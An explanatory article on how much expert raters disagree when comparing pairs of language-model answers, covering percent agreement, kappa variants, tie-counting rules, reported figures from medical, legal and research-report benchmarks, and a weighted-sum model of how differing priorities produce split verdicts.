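# Disagreement among experts who judge machine answers

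## How experts compare two answers and how their agreement is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions that have no answer key. Researchers often evaluate these answers by pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads two answers to the same question and says which is better, sometimes with the option of calling a tie. Questions in medicine, law or science need raters who know the field, and even those raters often disagree. How much they appear to disagree depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

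### The task and its uses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of two answers that divided raters. The question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer works through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, while the other takes 53 words and amounts to "it depends on personal preference". Each rater had to judge which answer was better overall. The long answer is more complete and the short one more concise, so raters who weigh those qualities differently can reach opposite verdicts without misreading anything.

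The necklace pair comes from MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators compared each pair of answers. They could declare a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, another dataset in the same study, annotators scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues used the difference between the two scores as the preference.

Experts compare answers the same way non-specialists do, but on more demanding material. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of long research reports to a pool of 16 experts. At least three experts read each pair and picked the report they preferred overall, considering usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the question. In *CompareDR* (2026), reviewers choose A, B or a tie six times per pair, once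 for overall quality and once for each of five dimensions.

An expert rater is someone with a degree, a license or years of practice in the field of the question, but studies differ in what they require. The experts in the study by Lv and colleagues hold at least a master's degree, and the reports they judged range over law, business, science and health. The 105 experts who vote on machine-generated research ideas in *Ideation Arena* (2026) range from PhD students to faculty members, and each reported their own area of expertise. Studies can be stricter in licensed professions. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used ten physicians, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) used three certified psychiatrists.

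Researchers add up the verdicts over many pairs to rank systems on a leaderboard. They also use them to train reward models, which score answers and so guide the training of other models. A common kind, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a number r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If r_A is 1.1 higher than r_B, A has a 75% chance of winning, and if the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Finally, researchers use the verdicts to check automated judges, which are language models that compare or score answers in place of people. The standard for these judges is how well the experts agree with each other. The best automated judge that Philipp and colleagues tried reached a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' consensus, while a single physician reached 0.709 against the consensus of the other nine.

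### Percent agreement and the correction for chance

Understanding kappa starts with percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. It is easy to compute and understand, but some agreement happens by chance, and how much varies from study to study. Two raters who choose at random between two labels agree half the time, and with three labels they agree a third of the time. Chance agreement is higher still when most items have the same label. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two raters who label at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

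Kappa removes the luck. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, as a fraction of the agreement beyond chance that was there to achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for anything worse than chance. Suppose two experts agree on 75 of 100 pairs. If each picks answer A about half the time, they will both pick A by chance on 25% of pairs and both pick B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. If each instead picks A about 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the same 75 agreements give a kappa of (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22.

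The same 75 agreements score much lower in the skewed case because when one expert chooses B, the other usually chooses A. Each expert chooses B about 20 times, and they agree on only seven or eight of those pairs. In the balanced case, when one expert chooses B, the other agrees three times out of four.

The same verdicts can produce both halves of the example. If A is a new system and B an old one, and each expert picks A 80% of the time, kappa is 0.22. If the answers are instead labeled "left" and "right", in an order shuffled at random for each pair, the experts still agree on the same 75 pairs, but each picks the left-hand answer about half the time, and kappa rises to 0.50. Both figures are correct. With the system names as labels, the chance baseline already includes the general knowledge that the new system is better, so kappa measures whether the experts agree on the exceptions.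 *PriorProof* (2026), in which three raters compared pairs of formal mathematical proofs, includes a warning about the opposite mistake, which is to count every proof as its own category. Chance agreement would then shrink to almost nothing, and kappa would rise toward the raw percentage of agreement.

Skew also lowers kappa in real expert data. In a study by Philipp and colleagues, physicians labeled single answers as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was lower for the small model, at 0.618 versus 0.656, because the physicians' consensus rated only 13.6% of its answers correct and two physicians could often agree by saying "incorrect". In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers who checked answers for hallucinations gave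 the same verdict 74% of the time, but kappa was negative. This can happen because reviewers who each pass 85% of answers at random will agree on 74.5% of them. One remedy is a variant of kappa that always sets chance agreement at 50%, so it equals twice the observed agreement minus one. It gives 0.50 in both cases for the two experts above, but it discards the information about skew.

### Three or more raters

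Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance, which it estimates from how often each rater uses each label. Fleiss' kappa works for larger panels and estimates chance agreement from all the raters' labels pooled together. The two estimates are usually close. In a two-rater example by Artstein and Poesio with 70% agreement, the chance-corrected score is 0.348 using each rater's own proportions and 0.341 using pooled ones.

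On a panel, some raters may agree on an item while others do not, so Fleiss defines agreement as the share of rater pairs that agree. Three experts form three pairs, and if two experts prefer A and one prefers B, only one pair agrees. A 2-to-1 split therefore counts as 33% agreement, although two thirds of the panel chose the same answer. A panel that split 2 to 1 on every item would produce a majority every time but only 33% agreement, which is below the 50% expected if each expert flipped a coin.

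The votes in *PriorProof* show how much the agreement figure can depend on the measure used. The three raters were unanimous on 49 of 76 pairs of answers, or 64.5%. They split 2 to 1 on the other 27, where only one of the three possible pairs of raters agreed, so the average agreement between two raters was 76%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.519. Kappa also varied with the choice of answer pairs. For the same three raters, it was 0.750 on 12 textbook cases and 0.476 on the 64 pairs of the broader sample.

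Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For unordered labels and complete data, it differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction for sample size, so *DeepSurvey* (2026) reports only Fleiss' kappa. Alpha is useful because it can be calculated even when some experts haven't judged every item, and because it can give some disagreements more weight than others. In a study by Philipp and colleagues, physicians rated questions as easy, medium or hard. The researchers squared the distance between ratings, so a disagreement between "easy" and "hard" counted four times as much as one between "easy" and "medium".

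The intraclass correlation (ICC), used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the rated answers rather than from error. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) gives an example with a true variance of 9.6 and an error variance of 12.8, so the ICC is 9.6 / 22.4 = 0.43. The ICC therefore depends on the answers as well as the raters. With an error variance of 0.5, for example, equally careful raters would get an ICC of 0.80 if the answers differed widely in quality (a true variance of 2), but only 0.33 if the answers were all about equally good (a true variance of 0.25).

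There are ten forms of the ICC, and Koo and Li urge researchers to state which one they computed. A rater who is always one point harsher than the others lowers some forms but not others. Some forms measure the reliability of a single rater's scores, while others measure the reliability of an average across several raters. In the example just given, averaging three raters with independent errors would raise the ICC from 0.33 to 0.60, even though the raters agreed no more with each other.

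### What to do with ties

When experts can call a tie instead of having to choose A or B, whoever measures their agreement has to decide how much a tie disagrees with a vote for A. Most people would probably say it disagrees less than a vote for B does. *DeepSurvey* treats A, B and "tie" as three unrelated labels, so both disagreements count the same. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version of the coefficient that gives partial credit for smaller disagreements.

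The choice matters more than one might expect. Two experts might again agree on 75 of 100 pairs, with both picking A on 33, both picking B on 33 and both calling a tie on 9. On another 20 pairs, split evenly among the possible combinations, one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. On the last 5, they pick opposite winners.

| How "tie" against a winner counts | Agreement, with partial credit | Kappa |
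|---|---|---|
| Full disagreement | 75% | 0.61 |
| Half a disagreement | 85% | 0.69 |
| A quarter (squared distance) | 90% | 0.75 |
| Pairs with any tie left out | 93% | 0.86 |

No expert in this example changed a verdict. Forbidding ties does not solve the problem either. If the experts flipped a coin whenever they would have called a tie, they would agree on about 80 pairs, but some of that agreement would be due to chance.

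An agreement figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how ties were counted, and that information is sometimes missing. For the 69.8% agreement among raters in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), the individual votes and the handling of ties can no longer be recovered. *Ideation Arena* counts a tie as half a vote for each side and reports, for overall quality, a pairwise agreement of 56.8% and an alpha of about 0.60. If both figures came from the same count, the alpha would have to be lower than the percentage, because it corrects for chance and agreement was imperfect. In a plain two-way choice, 56.8% would mean a kappa of roughly 0.14. The percentage and the alpha must therefore score disagreements differently, and comparing either one with another study's figure could easily mislead.

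### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Researchers usually describe their coefficients in words that go back to *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Landis and Koch were discussing how two neurologists had classified patients with suspected multiple sclerosis. They called kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", and they described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". Changing only the tie rule moves the two experts in the table from the bottom of "substantial" to "almost perfect".

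Other conventions are stricter. McHugh, in a guide to kappa for health researchers, considers any value below 0.60 inadequate. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.53 among experts who judged whether answers stated particular claims. The researchers call this "moderate", which is correct on the 1977 scale, but also report that it fell below both minimums they had set in advance, 0.80 and 0.667.

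*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* takes the more sensible view that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. A leaderboard can be reliable even when individual verdicts are noisy, because it averages thousands of them. When *Ideation Arena* repeatedly dropped half of the raters and ranked the systems again, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.980 with the full one. This averaging doesn't help someone who needs to know whether one particular medical answer is better than another.

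### What a split verdict could mean

McHugh justifies a strict standard by reasoning that when two raters disagree, only one can be correct, so 80% agreement means that 20% of the data are wrong. This is reasonable for a laboratory slide that either shows abnormal cells or does not. But the same guide quotes Jacob Cohen, who devised kappa, as saying that typically "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments". The psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed attributed their conflicting scores to different, internally coherent ideas of good care, so their disagreement is hard to describe as error. High agreement does not prove correctness either, since two observers may share a prejudice, as Artstein and Poesio note.

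No coefficient of agreement can show why two raters disagreed. In the necklace question, one rater preferred the long answer and the other the short one. The long answer may contain a mistake that its supporter overlooked. Both raters may have read carefully, but one wanted a list of considerations and the other a quick reply. Or they may have pictured different people, because the question doesn't say who the gift is for. The disagreement counts the same toward kappa in all three cases, but the first requires correcting the mistake, the second requires deciding whose wants should count, and the third requires a clearer question.

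## How often qualified raters disagree

Two experts judging which of two machine answers is better overall typically agree on about 70% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Reported figures range from 55% to nearly 100%, but much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers asked and how they counted ties.

### Saying which answer is better

The slowest and most careful comparisons come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, which includes tasks from 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and industrial engineering. For 220 of these tasks, graders from the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. The main comparison was between a model's work and a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and graders explained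 their rankings in writing. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Patwardhan and colleagues reported 70.8% agreement between two graders of the same piece of work. They scored a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and defined agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between the two graders' scores. A tie against a preference therefore counts as half an agreement, so 70.8% is not the share of identical verdicts. They did not report a kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, but we can calculate its upper limit. Two graders who draw verdicts at random from the same mix would average at least 50% agreement under this formula, so agreement beyond chance is at most (0.708 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.42.

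Lv and colleagues arrived at almost the same number with much shorter comparisons. The guidelines suggested 10 to 15 minutes for each pair of research reports, and the experts could not call a tie. They did not need a background in the topic, but they could skip a pair too far from what they knew. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, whereas three coin flips would match 25% of the time.

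To help their experts agree, Lv and colleagues also required each one to judge 20 practice pairs before starting and match at least 80% of the labels the researchers had settled on. The researchers gave all the experts the same order of priorities for close calls and reviewed any batch in which kappa fell below 0.4. The experts still split on 42% of the pairs, so a lack of instructions is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed.

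Two other studies from 2026 report lower figures. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI asked five experts, four with PhDs, to judge reports that answered computer science questions. The experts gave gold, silver and bronze medals to three reports at a time, with ties allowed, and the researchers converted the medals into 600 pairwise comparisons. Two experts judged each comparison, and they agreed on 55.0% of them.

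In *MedSonor* (2026), which tests a medical model that can listen to clinical audio, six physicians judged the same 18 comparisons. Pairs of physicians agreed 59.6% of the time, though with so few items the 95% interval is wide, from 46% to 74%. All six made the same choice on only four of the 18. Each physician completed 120 comparisons in about an hour and a half, or 45 seconds per comparison. This speed may have lowered their agreement, but more time alone does not seem to raise agreement much, since GDPval's graders took over an hour per comparison and agreed no more often than the experts who read research reports.

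Agreement on pairwise comparisons is sometimes much higher. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two evaluators who did not discuss their judgments agreed on 110 of 120 pairs, with a kappa of 0.810. With only two evaluators, it is hard to tell whether the better answer was obvious or they happened to want the same things from an answer.

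### Checking an answer against a reference

Raters agree more often when they have something to check an answer against. The ten physicians in the German clinical study by Philipp and colleagues marked five answers to each of 200 shared questions as correct or incorrect, with a reference answer on the screen. Across all 45 pairs of physicians, agreement averaged 84.1% and kappa averaged 0.612.

The physicians still disagreed on about one answer in six. They worked without discussion or joint training, and each had to decide how much an answer could leave out, because a "correct" answer had to be sufficiently complete as well as free of false statements. They could also abstain if they lacked the expertise, and the researchers excluded abstentions from the calculation. This probably raised agreement somewhat, because physicians abstained more on hard questions, with a median rate of 13.7%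 on the hardest group and 2.7% on the easiest. When the same physicians rated the difficulty of each question without a reference to guide them, their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.208.

Raters have less to decide when the criteria are narrower. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers checked answers to open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams against a list of yes-or-no criteria. They agreed on 94.5% of 200 judgments, with a kappa of 0.82.

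The highest agreement comes from Google DeepMind's benchmark of professional work with visual material such as blueprints and medical scans. For each of 50 tasks, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, had three experts in the relevant field independently mark one piece of a model's work pass or fail on each criterion of a rubric. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of these judgments, all three agreed on 99.7%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.996. About 30% of the judgments were fails and chance agreement was only 57.6%, so a skew toward passes does not explain the high agreement.

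Singh and colleagues consider such agreement unsurprising, since each criterion specifies an expected value, a tolerance or a required element. They also studied only criteria with high weights, so experts might agree less on minor points of formatting. The comparison with GDPval is still striking, because both studies asked professionals to judge professional work and used the same agreement formula. But the experts in MKA never had to say which of two pieces of work was better. Another expert had already chosen what to check and weighted each check from 1 to 5. Two professionals could agree on every item of such a list and still disagree about the weights.

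| Study | Field | Raters | Task | Ties allowed | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 44 occupations | Professionals in the same occupation | Compare model and human work | Yes, half credit | 70.8% | At most 0.42 (calculated) |
| Lv and colleagues | Research reports on many subjects | 3 of 16 experts per pair | Compare two reports | No | 71.4% | 0.428 |
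| Hwang and colleagues | Computer science | 2 of 5 experts per pair | Rank three reports | Yes, no credit | 55.0% | – |
| *MedSonor* | Medicine | 6 physicians | Compare two answers | Yes, no credit | 59.6% | – |
| Philipp and colleagues | Medicine | 10 physicians | Mark as correct or incorrect | Does not apply | 84.1% | 0.612 |
| *BLUEX v2* | University entrance exams | 2 reviewers | Apply yes-or-no criteria | Does not apply | 94.5% | 0.82 |
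| Singh and colleagues | Professional work with visual material | 3 experts per piece of work | Apply pass-or-fail criteria | Does not apply | 99.8% | 0.996 |

"No credit" in the table means that a tie against a preference counts as a full disagreement.

### Disagreements that are really about ties

An older medical study shows how much of the disagreement can involve ties. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024) had doctors in radiology and pathology compare pairs of answers to 400 questions from the public. Two doctors judged each pair on six points, such as which answer was more correct and which posed a higher risk of harm. On each point they could choose A, B, "tie" if the answers were equally good, or "neither" if they were equally bad.

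Agreement was poor. On correctness, the doctors agreed on 36% to 49% of pairs, depending on the batch of questions. Chance alone would have produced 25% to 42%, so kappa was between about 0.07 and 0.27. Over all six points, the doctors gave different verdicts 1,239 times out of 2,400, but they preferred opposite answers in only 138 of these cases (11%). In 819 (66%), one doctor preferred an answer and the other called a tie. The rest involved a verdict of "neither".

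Some of this disagreement probably reflects the doctors' habits in calling ties more than their views of the answers. One of the six points they judged was efficiency, meaning accurate information with no important omissions and no padding. In the last batch, the two doctors agreed on efficiency for 11% of pairs, exactly the level expected by chance. If they had used the four labels in the same proportions, chance agreement would have been at least 25%. They must therefore have used the labels very differently, most likely because one was much readier to call a tie.

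Ties are less common in some studies. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from researchers who compared answers about scientific literature, and only 8% were ties. In the 2024 medical study, exactly one of the two doctors called a tie in 39% of all judgments. The counting rule matters more when raters call ties more often.

Agreement in the 2024 study rises from 48% to 74% if "neither" counts as a tie and, as in GDPval, a pair earns half credit when one rater calls it a tie and the other prefers one answer. The higher figure is not necessarily a better measure, because a doctor who called every pair a tie would earn at least half credit on each.

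The rule has a similar effect in the study of computer science reports. Hwang and colleagues write that half credit would raise the experts' agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. This can't be right, because half credit can recover at most half of the missing 45 points, which would give 77.5%. The 82.9% figure makes sense if they gave full credit. In that case, only one of the two experts called a tie in 27.9% of comparisons, and half credit would raise agreement to about 69%.

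If that reading is correct, much of the gap between the three larger comparison studies disappears. On the half-credit scale, agreement is about 69% in Hwang and colleagues' study and 70.8% in GDPval. The 71.4% from Lv and colleagues is roughly comparable, even though their experts could not call ties. An expert who sees no difference and has to guess will match a colleague's preference about half the time, which is the credit the formula gives. The half-credit scale gives slightly higher agreement than forced choices would, because it counts two experts who both call a tie as agreeing fully, while two who both guess would match only half the time.

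Leaving out ties raises agreement further. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which *MindTailor* (2026) uses as its benchmark, people agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as a separate verdict and 81% of the time without them. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) found that dropping ties raised kappa between an automated judge and clinicians from 0.583 to 0.715. The remaining pairs, on which both sides had a preference, are likely to be easier to judge.

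### How far apart the answers are

Raters should agree more when one answer is clearly better. Hwang and colleagues tested this by recalculating agreement for subsets of the six systems in their study. Agreement was 55.3% for the systems the experts had ranked first and second, which were versions of the same tool, and 73.1% for those ranked first and last. When a system from the middle of the ranking was added to the first and last, agreement fell to 64.1%.

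Six systems form 15 pairs, so 600 comparisons give about 40 per pair if all pairs came up equally often. With samples that small, an 18-point gap could be partly luck. But GDPval shows the same tendency. Its graders agreed most on work by the weakest models, which they could most easily tell apart from the human's.

A wide gap in quality also raises agreement by skewing the verdicts. If nearly every grader prefers the human's work to a weak model's, the agreement expected by chance is high, so percent agreement can rise while kappa stays the same or falls. Neither study reports kappa separately for each group of systems, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is due to skew.

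Lv and colleagues deliberately made their comparisons hard because they wanted pairs that would teach a model fine distinctions. Before showing the experts any reports, they removed those with obvious errors or disorganized citations and kept only the two best for each question. The 71.4% agreement rate therefore applies to decent reports of similar quality, and the same experts would probably have agreed more often on an unfiltered sample.

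Agreement figures also go out of date because they depend on which answers the experts compare. The best model in GDPval's 2025 tests matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In MKA's 2026 tests, the three best models were statistically indistinguishable on the harder criteria. Experts comparing answers from those three models would probably agree less often than GDPval's graders did, even if they were just as careful.

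### The subject and the question

Agreement also varies modestly by subject. Among the research reports, Fleiss' kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Because the experts had two choices and the reports appeared in random order, chance agreement was about 50%. The kappas therefore correspond to agreement on about 75% of pairs in law and 67% in the arts.

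Lv and colleagues attribute the order to how easily a reader can verify the claims in each field. This is plausible, but the pairs of reports may also have been closer in quality in some fields than in others. Even in law, two experts disagreed about a quarter of the time. Experts can check many of the facts in a report and still have no way to verify which report is better.

Agreement varies much more with the kind of question than with the field. Within one study, kappa is about 0.16 higher for law than for the arts, but it is 0.996 for MKA's pass-or-fail criteria. The German clinical study falls between these extremes because its physicians had a reference answer but still had to decide how complete an answer needed to be.

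A narrow question does not guarantee agreement, however. In the comparisons used by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, clinicians also judged which of two answers was better on particular criteria, and their kappa for safety was only 0.306. Which answer is safer is a narrower question than which is better, but clinicians still have no reference to check against. Most pairs may also have been about equally safe, which would leave few real differences to agree on.

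Some of the disagreement has little to do with machine answers. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians chose what to do in 50 clinical cases. Pairs of physicians made the same choice in 38% to 82% of the cases, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.244. The physicians read no generated text, so its length or style could not have divided them. Physicians who would treat a patient differently are unlikely to agree on which answer gives the better advice.

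### Which figures can be compared

Comparisons are safest within a single study, where the instructions and the tie rule stay the same. We can reasonably conclude from the research reports that experts agreed more on law than on the arts, though the reason is uncertain.

Agreement rates can be compared across studies only if the tasks are similar and ties are treated the same way. GDPval's 70.8% and the 71.4% for research reports are roughly comparable, because both are for overall verdicts and giving ties half credit is close to forcing a choice. The 55.0% of Hwang and colleagues should be converted before it is compared with either figure. Agreement in *MedSonor* cannot be converted without knowing how many of its disagreements involved a tie. Half credit would put it anywhere from 59.6% to about 80%, depending on that number.

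The figures that Hwang and colleagues list from other benchmarks of research reports have the same problem. Agreement was 68% in one and 84% in another, and a third reports a kappa of 0.87 instead of a percentage. Each benchmark compared three to seven systems. Hwang and colleagues attribute their own lower figure partly to their strict tie rule and partly to including several systems of similar quality. It isn't possible to tell from these numbers whose experts were more reliable.

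Kappa makes it easier to compare studies with different chance levels, but it does not make different tasks equivalent. The German physicians' kappa of 0.612 is higher than the 0.428 for research reports, but the physicians had a reference answer, so the difference does not show that they are more consistent judges than the people who read the reports. The contrast between GDPval and MKA shows how much agreement depends on the question when the raters and the material are similar.

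An automated judge's agreement with experts needs to be compared with the experts' agreement with each other, calculated on the same items with the same formula. GDPval does this, reporting 66% agreement between its automated grader and experts alongside 71% between the experts themselves. The same 66% would look strong beside the 55.0% from computer science and weak beside MKA's 99.8%.

Researchers could make most of these conversions unnecessary by publishing how often each combination of verdicts occurred, such as A with B or A with a tie. Hosseini and colleagues did this in 2024, so anyone can recalculate their raters' agreement under a different tie rule.

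## How different weights lead to different verdicts

The raters may have split over the necklace question because some cared more about completeness and others about conciseness. A simple model from decision theory describes such choices and, with a few assumptions about the answers, predicts how often two raters with different priorities will disagree.

### Adding up the properties

The model comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook. A rater scores each answer on each property, multiplies each score by the property's weight and adds up the results, and the answer with the higher total wins. Developers of language models often use the same sum in training. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes it as the default way to combine rubric scores during training.

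Suppose answer A scores 9 out of 10 for completeness and 4 for conciseness, while answer B scores 6 and 8. Two raters, Maria and Tom, agree on all four scores. Maria gives completeness a weight of 0.7 and conciseness 0.3, and Tom does the reverse.

| | Total for A | Total for B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6 | A |
| Tom | 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4 | B |

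The verdict depends only on the differences between the two answers' scores. Answer A leads by 3 points on completeness and trails by 4 on conciseness, so a rater who gives completeness a weight of w and conciseness a weight of 1 − w prefers A when 3w is greater than 4(1 − w). The verdict changes at w = 4/7, or about 0.57. Raters who weight completeness at 0.60 and 0.95 would therefore both choose A, while raters who weight it at 0.55 and 0.60 would disagree.

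If one answer is at least as good as another on every property and better on some, it scores higher under any positive weights. Maria and Tom can therefore disagree only when each answer is better on some property. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) makes the same point about graduate admissions. Any committee prefers an applicant with high test scores and grades to one with low test scores and grades, but the choice is hard when applicants have one without the other.

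### How often two raters would disagree

To go from one pair of answers to a rate of disagreement across many pairs, we need to know how answers typically differ in completeness and conciseness. The simplest assumption is that the two differences are uncorrelated and follow bell curves of equal width centered on zero.

Each pair of answers is a point on a graph, with A's lead in completeness on the horizontal axis and its lead in conciseness on the vertical axis. Maria's weights define a straight line through the center, and she prefers A for points on one side and B for points on the other. Tom's weights define another line through the center, at a different angle. The two lines divide the graph into four wedges, and Maria and Tom disagree about the points in two opposite wedges.

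Under these assumptions the points are spread evenly in all directions, so the share of points in those two wedges depends only on how wide they are. Their width equals the angle θ between the raters' weights, drawn as arrows from the center to (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). The disagreement rate is this angle as a fraction of a half-turn:

disagreement rate = θ / π

The cosine of θ is (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42 / 0.58, or about 0.72, so θ is about 43.6 degrees. Maria and Tom would therefore disagree on 43.6 / 180, or about 24%, of pairs and agree on the other 76%, which gives a kappa of about 0.52.

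Vijaykumar and Reich (2022), in *Classification as Direction Recovery*, prove this formula for two rules that sort items into two classes by a weighted sum. It holds for any number of properties, provided the distribution of differences is the same in every direction. This condition is stricter than a lack of correlation, but the bell curves above satisfy it.

Disagreement falls when raters share a major priority. Suppose Maria and Tom each give half their weight to accuracy and divide the other half between completeness and conciseness in the same proportions as before. If differences in accuracy are also as large as differences in the other two qualities and uncorrelated with them, Maria and Tom disagree on only 14% of pairs.

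### Why trade-offs raise the rate

Completeness and conciseness often pull against each other, since adding material makes an answer longer. McClelland derives a formula for how closely two weighted sums track each other when the properties are correlated. If the correlation between completeness and conciseness is ρ, the correlation between Maria's and Tom's totals is

r = (0.42 + 0.58ρ) / (0.58 + 0.42ρ)

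With bell-shaped differences, the disagreement rate is the angle whose cosine is r, again divided by π. When ρ is 0, this gives the same 24% as before. When ρ is −0.8, r falls to −0.18 and the raters disagree on 56% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random.

The increase has two causes. First, fewer pairs have one answer ahead on both properties, and Maria and Tom can't disagree on those pairs. Their share falls from half when the properties are uncorrelated to about 20% at a correlation of −0.8. Second, the leads in the remaining pairs become more similar in size. Maria and Tom disagree whenever A's lead on one property is between 3/7 and 7/3 of B's lead on the other, so closer leads make disagreement more likely. Their disagreement rate on the remaining pairs rises from 48% to 70%.

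The table gives disagreement rates for three pairs of raters.

| Weights on completeness | Correlation +0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 14% | 24% | 35% | 56% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 7% | 13% | 19% | 34% |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 7% | 11% | 14% | 17% |

The raters' weights differ by the same amount in the last two rows, but strong trade-offs cause twice as much disagreement in the row where one rater favors completeness and the other conciseness. In these trade-offs, one answer's lead in completeness is usually about as large as the other's lead in conciseness, so the verdict depends mostly on which property a rater weights more.

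Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, showed that weights make little difference when the properties are uncorrelated or rise together, as older research had claimed more generally. With up to ten uncorrelated properties, totals with equal weights and totals with rank-order weights had a squared correlation of at least about 0.79. At 0.79, by the angle formula, the two totals would still give opposite winners in about 15% of pairs. Newman then reanalyzed an automobile club's ratings of 24 cars, where some properties, such as fuel economy and acceleration, conflicted. Three ways of setting the weights produced three different "best" cars.

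McClelland argues that strong trade-offs are normal in hard decisions. Once people discard every option that another beats on all counts, the remaining options can gain on one property only by losing on another. When McClelland simulated such options with two properties, the correlations between the properties ranged from −0.73 to −1, depending on how severe the trade-off was. This may apply to the research reports that Lv and colleagues gave their experts, since the researchers had already removed the weak ones. But most collections of answer pairs include some in which one answer is better on all counts, and these pairs weaken the correlation.

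Longer answers are not always more complete, either. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compares language models' answers to questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design chips, with answers that people had accepted. Of the models' answers, 69.1% were verbose and 49.0% did not fully cover the accepted answer, so at least 18% were both verbose and incomplete. The correlation of −0.8 is an illustrative assumption, and the real figure will vary with the questions and models.

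A much weaker trade-off would produce the agreement rates that researchers observe. At a correlation of −0.2, Maria and Tom would agree on 71% of pairs, about the same rate as the experts who compared research reports. Many other combinations of weights, correlations and careless mistakes would give the same figure, so the match is not evidence that different weights cause the disagreement.

### When a weighted sum is the wrong model

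A weighted sum lets strengths make up for any weakness, which is unreasonable when the weakness is dangerous. Suppose a medical answer recommends a harmful dose and scores 2 for accuracy but 10 each for completeness and conciseness, while a safe answer scores 9 for accuracy and 5 each for the other two. With weights of 0.4 for accuracy and 0.3 each for the others, the dangerous answer wins 6.8 to 6.6. A physician who noticed the dose would probably reject that answer however good the rest was.

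Researchers who train models on rubric scores have run into the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes setting the whole score to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts criteria into groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Both rules avoid the dangerous-dose result, but they are for scoring models and don't show how experts decide.

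A property can also stop mattering once an answer has enough of it. Suppose a rater thinks an answer with a completeness score of 6 covers everything the person asking needs. That rater sees no difference in completeness between A and B, and prefers B for its conciseness even with a weight of 0.7 on completeness. The verdict results from the rater's standard for completeness, but someone who saw only the verdict might conclude that the rater cares little about completeness.

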